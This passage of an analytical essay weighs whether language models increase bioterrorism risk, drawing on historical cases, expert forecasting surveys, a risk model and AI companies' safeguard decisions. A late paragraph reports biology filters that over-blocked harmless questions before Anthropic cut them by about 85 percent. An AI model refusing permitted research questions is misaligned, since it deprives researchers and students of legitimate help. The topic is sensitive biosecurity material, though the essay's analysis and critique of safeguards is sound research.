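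Sandbrink also thinks models could reduce the problems of secrecy by directing laboratory robots. A small team could then do the work of a large one, and small teams are easier to coordinate and hide. Transformer reported in early 2026 that such robots were reducing the need for manual skill, but that much of the work still had too many steps to automate fully. He worries, too, that models will make biological weapons look easy. Al-Qaeda made its first serious attempt only after American officials had spoken publicly about the danger. A model could therefore increase the number of attempts even if it did little to help them succeed.

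### Whether a bomb maker's success carries over

Brent and McKelvey go further and reject the idea that tacit knowledge offers much protection. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, sets out their reasoning. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody does. They break practical skill into separate abilities and argue that a language model can explain each one. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training, who taught himself from the internet to make explosives and built a bomb in 2011. He had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems, and they say his chemistry was clearly more complex than ordinary laboratory work with animal viruses.

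One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own stories partly supports them. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements on sapphire so good that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the results. After the Soviet Union fell, a visitor showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The trick can be described in one sentence, and a model could have passed it on if anyone had written it down. But even after seeing it done, the British team needed about a year to match the results.

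Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity group SecureBio, suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because remembering so many scattered facts takes years of experience. His group wrote a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and in 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it. In 2023, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had doubted that a machine could ever judge whether cells were healthy. The test result suggests that more of an expert's skill can be put into words than she assumed, but it doesn't settle her doubt, because a person in the lab must first notice that something is wrong.

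Aum offers the best check on whether a chemical case carries over to biology, because the same organisation tried both. With the same leaders, wealth and need for secrecy, it made a nerve agent that killed people but never made a biological weapon that did. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines both efforts. At its launch, Richard Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In *Large Language Models and Biorisk*, D’Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin fear that models will act as a "step-ladder" over practical barriers, but they too think that dangerous chemistry takes somewhat less know-how than virology. Brent and McKelvey compare the two fields by complexity, but a long, complex chemical procedure can still work the same way every time.

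Breivik's case has two other weaknesses as evidence. Brent and McKelvey picked a man who succeeded, so his case shows that an amateur can learn difficult practical work from text, but not how many others tried and gave up. He also had no language model. If his success does carry over to biology, it means that amateurs can do more without a model than skeptics believe, but it is not direct evidence of uplift. For evidence of uplift, Brent and McKelvey rely on conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But accurate guidance was not enough to establish uplift in the laboratory trial, where newer models did not help significantly more novices finish the core tasks.

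Breivik's persistence may apply to biology more readily than the rest of his case. Danzig and his colleagues found that Aum often bumbled, and that even marginal groups can succeed with some luck and time for trial and error. A model that catches errors early would shorten that trial and error in both biology and chemistry.

### Old science and new

Byrnes also applied his objection about future science to the Soviet programme, because it used the science of the 1980s. Grilo had responded that defences would improve too. Grilo still guessed that the risk would rise, but thought Ord's figure was too high.

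Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is wary of such predictions because new tools bring new problems that take expertise to solve. She recalled similar alarm about the gene-editing method CRISPR, and said that scientists were still learning how it worked ten years later. Adalja (2015) notes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* that in 2008 an American commission predicted an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred, which is a reason to give later warnings less weight, but not to ignore them.

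Bergen reviews the same history but is more worried than Thorstad. He describes decades of crude weapons and failed plots. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it made only weak mustard gas. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers that have limited such groups so far. According to interviews he cites with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, the group used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved biological weapons, but it shows that such groups will adopt AI tools.

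Another objection is that the kind of agent matters. Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who had advised an EU government on biological safety, commented that the Soviets stockpiled tons of material because a biological attack needs a large delivery system. Without one, he wrote, it would never be more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, answered that this overlooks contagion, since an agent that passes from person to person can reach most of the world from a small start. Kaufman is right that failures to spread a non-contagious agent are weak evidence about a contagious one, but contagion solves only the delivery problem. An attacker would still have to obtain or make the agent and keep it infectious.

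Contagion also makes a weapon less attractive to most attackers. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that nobody can aim or time a spreading virus, and that a vaccination campaign to protect one's own side would be hard to hide. These reasons for the rarity of attacks are separate from the difficulty of making a weapon, so a better chatbot would not remove them.

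### How much a few failures can prove

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. The FBI concluded that one American weapons researcher, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He already had the skills and access that outsiders lack.

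A small number of failures cannot rule out a substantial chance of success. Suppose that 20 similar groups had tried to cause mass casualties, each with the same independent chance p of success, and all had failed. The probability of that is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5 percent only when p reaches about 14 percent. Twenty failures would therefore be compatible with a success rate of 10 percent, and at that rate ten more attempts would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. The same 5 percent threshold puts the upper limit on p at about 45 percent after five failures, and at 95 percent if Aum is the only case counted.

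Historians also know something about how each group failed. Past programmes had trouble with basic understanding, laboratory technique, production and management, which suggests an attacker has to get many things right. If an attack had five stages and a group had a 50 percent chance of completing each, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time. A model that raised the chance at one stage to 90 percent would raise the overall chance to just under 6 percent, while a model that did so at all five would raise it to 59 percent. So far researchers have measured how much models help with planning and parts of the laboratory work. Götting says the operational side of an attack is less well understood.

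## What experts, forecasters and AI companies conclude

In Part 13, Thorstad writes that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate, and he treats this as a consensus that Ord has to overcome. If he is right about the experts, readers who know no biology have a reason to doubt the estimate before they look at the arguments.

### Whether most experts are skeptical

A commenter called ClimateDoc checked the evidence in Part 10 and counted two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Jefferson and colleagues at King's College London wrote one of the papers. *Heightened biosecurity threat is often exaggerated* (2014), a news item about the group, reports that they held a workshop that February and stressed that engineering biology would still take complex skills and equipment. They were assessing how much synthetic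 biology added to the threat of attack, not the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they wrote eight years before ChatGPT.

Thorstad replied that he thought his claim was uncontroversial. He asked Laas, the gene technologist who had supported him in the comments, to say so publicly. JWS, a commenter who generally admires Thorstad's work, answered that Thorstad might be right but had not shown it, because he had never said which experts he meant or what share of them agreed with him. ClimateDoc asked again what the claim was based on and got no answer in the thread.

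JWS also accused Thorstad of selective reporting about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters and domain experts tried to persuade one another. Thorstad had mentioned that the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) cut their median estimate of the biological risk from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent, but he left out the domain experts, whose median rose from 0.7 to 1 percent. JWS doubted that the gap between 1 percent and Ord's 3.3 percent amounted to deep skepticism.

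The complaint is fair, but the experts' figure is weak evidence too. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 of the 169 participants counted as biorisk experts, and eight of those were graduate students. Only seven answered the final survey. With so few people, the rise in their figure from 0.7 to 1 percent may reflect who dropped out rather than a change of mind. Grilo had pointed out that about 42 percent of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams warns against treating the biorisk experts as representative of their field.

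| Median estimate after the tournament | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was about four times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction was about a hundred times higher. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, roughly, that the experts expected about one in three such catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in 80. The groups therefore disagree mostly about what happens after a terrible pandemic has begun. Thorstad's evidence from the fossil record and from societies that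 recovered from plague is relevant to that question, and the superforecasters' answers are close to what he would expect.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological weapons attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that the experts may not have considered their answers together, or that they were thinking of other dangers, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

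A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, describes a search that found only three surveys on the question. One was the tournament. In another, from 2026, 13 of 25 invited biosecurity specialists took part, and they expressed significant concern about engineered pathogens but slightly more about natural ones. This is evidence that the field doesn't dismiss the danger, but experts could be concerned while assigning it almost any probability. Thorstad's claim about most experts may be true, but nobody has the data to support it. He could drop the claim and keep his other grounds for doubt, and he could still cite the superforecasters, whose estimate is nearly 300 times lower than Ord's.

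### Forecasts about language models

The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The third survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, dealt with language models directly. Bridget Williams and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The researchers then asked how that estimate would change if models reached certain levels of ability. The experts' median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

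If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, a 0.3 percent annual chance of one means 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5 percent chance means 1,500. Both figures are minimums, since an epidemic could kill far more. The extra 1,200 expected deaths a year would be a serious harm, but that figure is little evidence about the risk of extinction. If the higher rate held every year from 2027 to 2100, about 1.1 such epidemics would be expected, and about one in 33 of them would have to end humanity's prospects to produce Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. The survey gives no reason to think that so many would.

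Most respondents expected models to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models could probably also already perform strongly on long written questions about biological threats, the second ability.

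The experts might not put the risk at 1.5 percent now, because they gave that number while imagining an ability they thought was years away. A model passing the test early might mean that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had assumed. A later survey supports this reading. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result. The panel's median for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

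Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial of 153 novices. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, forecasting 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters were closest, forecasting 8 and 16 percent. So specialists had underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help a beginner in the laboratory. Thorstad would have predicted the second error.

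Three months later, 65 of the panel answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25 percent of the model group succeeded and only 5 percent of the internet group did, the median rose to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled their estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome. They expected only 7 percent of a model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. That may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoided several of the old mistakes.

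The 2025 study also gives grounds for optimism about safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. Two sets of precautions lowered that estimate to 0.4 percent, removing about nine tenths of the increase. The first would require companies to keep their leading models private and protect them against users who try to trick them into helping. The second would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Neither was fully in place when Transformer reported on the subject in early 2026. Companies were still publishing models that anyone could download and alter, and American law did not require any DNA seller to screen orders, although two senators had introduced a bill.

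All these estimates come from people who chose to spend a long time on the question. Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts and warned them that the survey might take five to 15 hours, and about 3 percent finished it. People who already worry about engineered pandemics are more likely to spend that long forecasting them, so the medians may be too high, though nobody knows by how much.

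### From a test result to a death toll

Forecasters who give a single number do not have to show how they reached it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the question into parts so that readers can dispute each one. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, and considers one kind of attacker, an individual or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model leaves out states and non-contagious agents. In simplified form it is a product of six terms:

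expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people of a given type, L is the fraction of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the fraction who would get past the other obstacles, such as the police. R is the fraction of capable people who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. In the notation used earlier for Ord's argument, A corresponds to N, R to m, and L and O together to s. E and D replace c because the model counts deaths rather than existential catastrophes.

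Righetti estimates the terms from past cases, interviews and a forecasting survey, then changes some of the estimates to represent a language model that guides people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

| Group | People (A) | Able to make a virus (L), before and after | Would try each year, per million (R), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
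| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E stays at about 20 percent and D stays at 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti runs the model many times with values drawn from the ranges, so the published results do not equal the product of the central figures. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, in which the chance rises from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

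In Righetti's scenario, most of the increase comes from the graduates. Eleven times as many of them can make a virus, and those who can are twice as likely to try, so their attempts rise 22-fold, while attempts by biologists with doctorates only double. Yet most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. If they are right that models help skilled people most, the scenario attributes too much of the increase to graduates and too little to biologists with doctorates.

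The 11 percent is an assumption. Righetti's scenario supposes that a future experiment shows that a model enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and that attackers who use it write plans that an expert panel like RAND's would call satisfactory. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the 95 percent confidence interval for the models' effect on finishing the core tasks reached only about 7 percentage points, and those tasks were a simplified version of the work. Graders also found no fully viable plan in Anthropic's trial with 33 biologists. The 1.0 percent estimate therefore depends on results that researchers have not yet observed, although nobody has run the laboratory test on the models of late 2026.

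R is even harder to estimate. The model assumes that, without AI help, 200,000 graduates could make a virus and 0.03 per million of them would try each year, which comes to one attempt in about 170 years. At ten times that rate, there would be one in about 17 years. The chance of seeing no attempts in 25 years is 86 percent at the lower rate and still 22 percent at the higher one, so 25 years without an attempt could not rule out a tenfold error. The deaths the model attributes to that group would then also be off by a factor of ten. Righetti's 90 percent range for the annual chance of an epidemic after AI coaching is therefore wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent.

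Righetti gives explicit values for the steps that Ord skipped and says where the values came from, which is a large improvement even if several are guesses. The model also doesn't support Ord's estimate, since its upper figure of 10 million deaths is little more than one person in a thousand worldwide.

### What the companies have decided

Outside assessments through 2024 mostly agreed with the skeptics. In January 2024, a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet. In December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* endorsed that conclusion for the models then available to the public.

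In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters that read users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the company's reasons for this precaution. Unlike a website, a model can help someone in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims. Equipment and synthetic DNA have also become cheaper, so a shortage of materials protects the public less than it used to.

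Anthropic was open about how little laboratory evidence it had. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which eight people did basic procedures, and it found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than people supposed. That idea held up poorly in a much larger trial in 2025, where the tasks were harder and few novices finished.

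OpenAI, which had called the uplift from GPT-4 mild at most, followed in July 2025. It announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat" the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and it activated the corresponding safeguards. That December, as Transformer noted, OpenAI was still describing a model as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm.

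By late 2026 Anthropic was more definite. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of its next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released the successor in two forms in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. That month OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It gave them its more serious Critical rating for cybersecurity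 but not for biology.

### When "cannot rule out" is enough

A company's statement that it cannot rule out uplift describes its evidence, and can be true even if its model gives no uplift. A trial as small as RAND's would almost inevitably fail to rule uplift out. Researchers have shown uplift in written plans by trained biologists and in novices' answers to difficult questions, but not in novices' laboratory work. Anthropic went further in its September 2026 judgement than in its 2025 position, but it still used the word "could" for the step from good advice to a finished weapon.

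Thorstad's demand for strong evidence applies with much less force here than it does to Ord, since it is not implausible at the outset that a system that outscores virologists on troubleshooting might help someone troubleshoot. The evidence needed also depends on the decision being made. Righetti values 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At the $5,000 per life that Thorstad uses to judge charitable spending, preventing the same deaths would be worth $60 million. If there is only a 1 percent chance that a model has crossed Righetti's thresholds, and filters would prevent all the extra deaths, the filters would be worth $1 billion a year by Righetti's measure and $600,000 by Thorstad's. Governments routinely spend far more than $5,000 to prevent a death, so someone could reject a large transfer of charitable funds on Thorstad's measure and still accept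 the filters.

Filters also hinder researchers and students by blocking harmless questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85 percent in August 2026, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. The company apparently thought that most of the earlier blocks did more harm than good. It could not have made that change if being unable to rule out harm were enough reason to block a question.

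Anthropic and OpenAI each write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their own models have passed. They have a commercial reason to find a model safe enough to sell, and perhaps another to make it sound powerful. Transformer noted that Anthropic had promised to define its next level of safeguards by the time a model reached the current one, and had not done so by February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company changed its threshold for new biological weapons in August, a month before it judged that its latest model did not reach it. The change may have been an improvement, but no outside body had to approve it.

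OpenAI gave SecureBio, the group behind the virology troubleshooting test, access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release for independent testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61 percent on that test, compared with 21.6 percent for experts, and describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio scored the model's own answers and did not compare how people performed with and without it.
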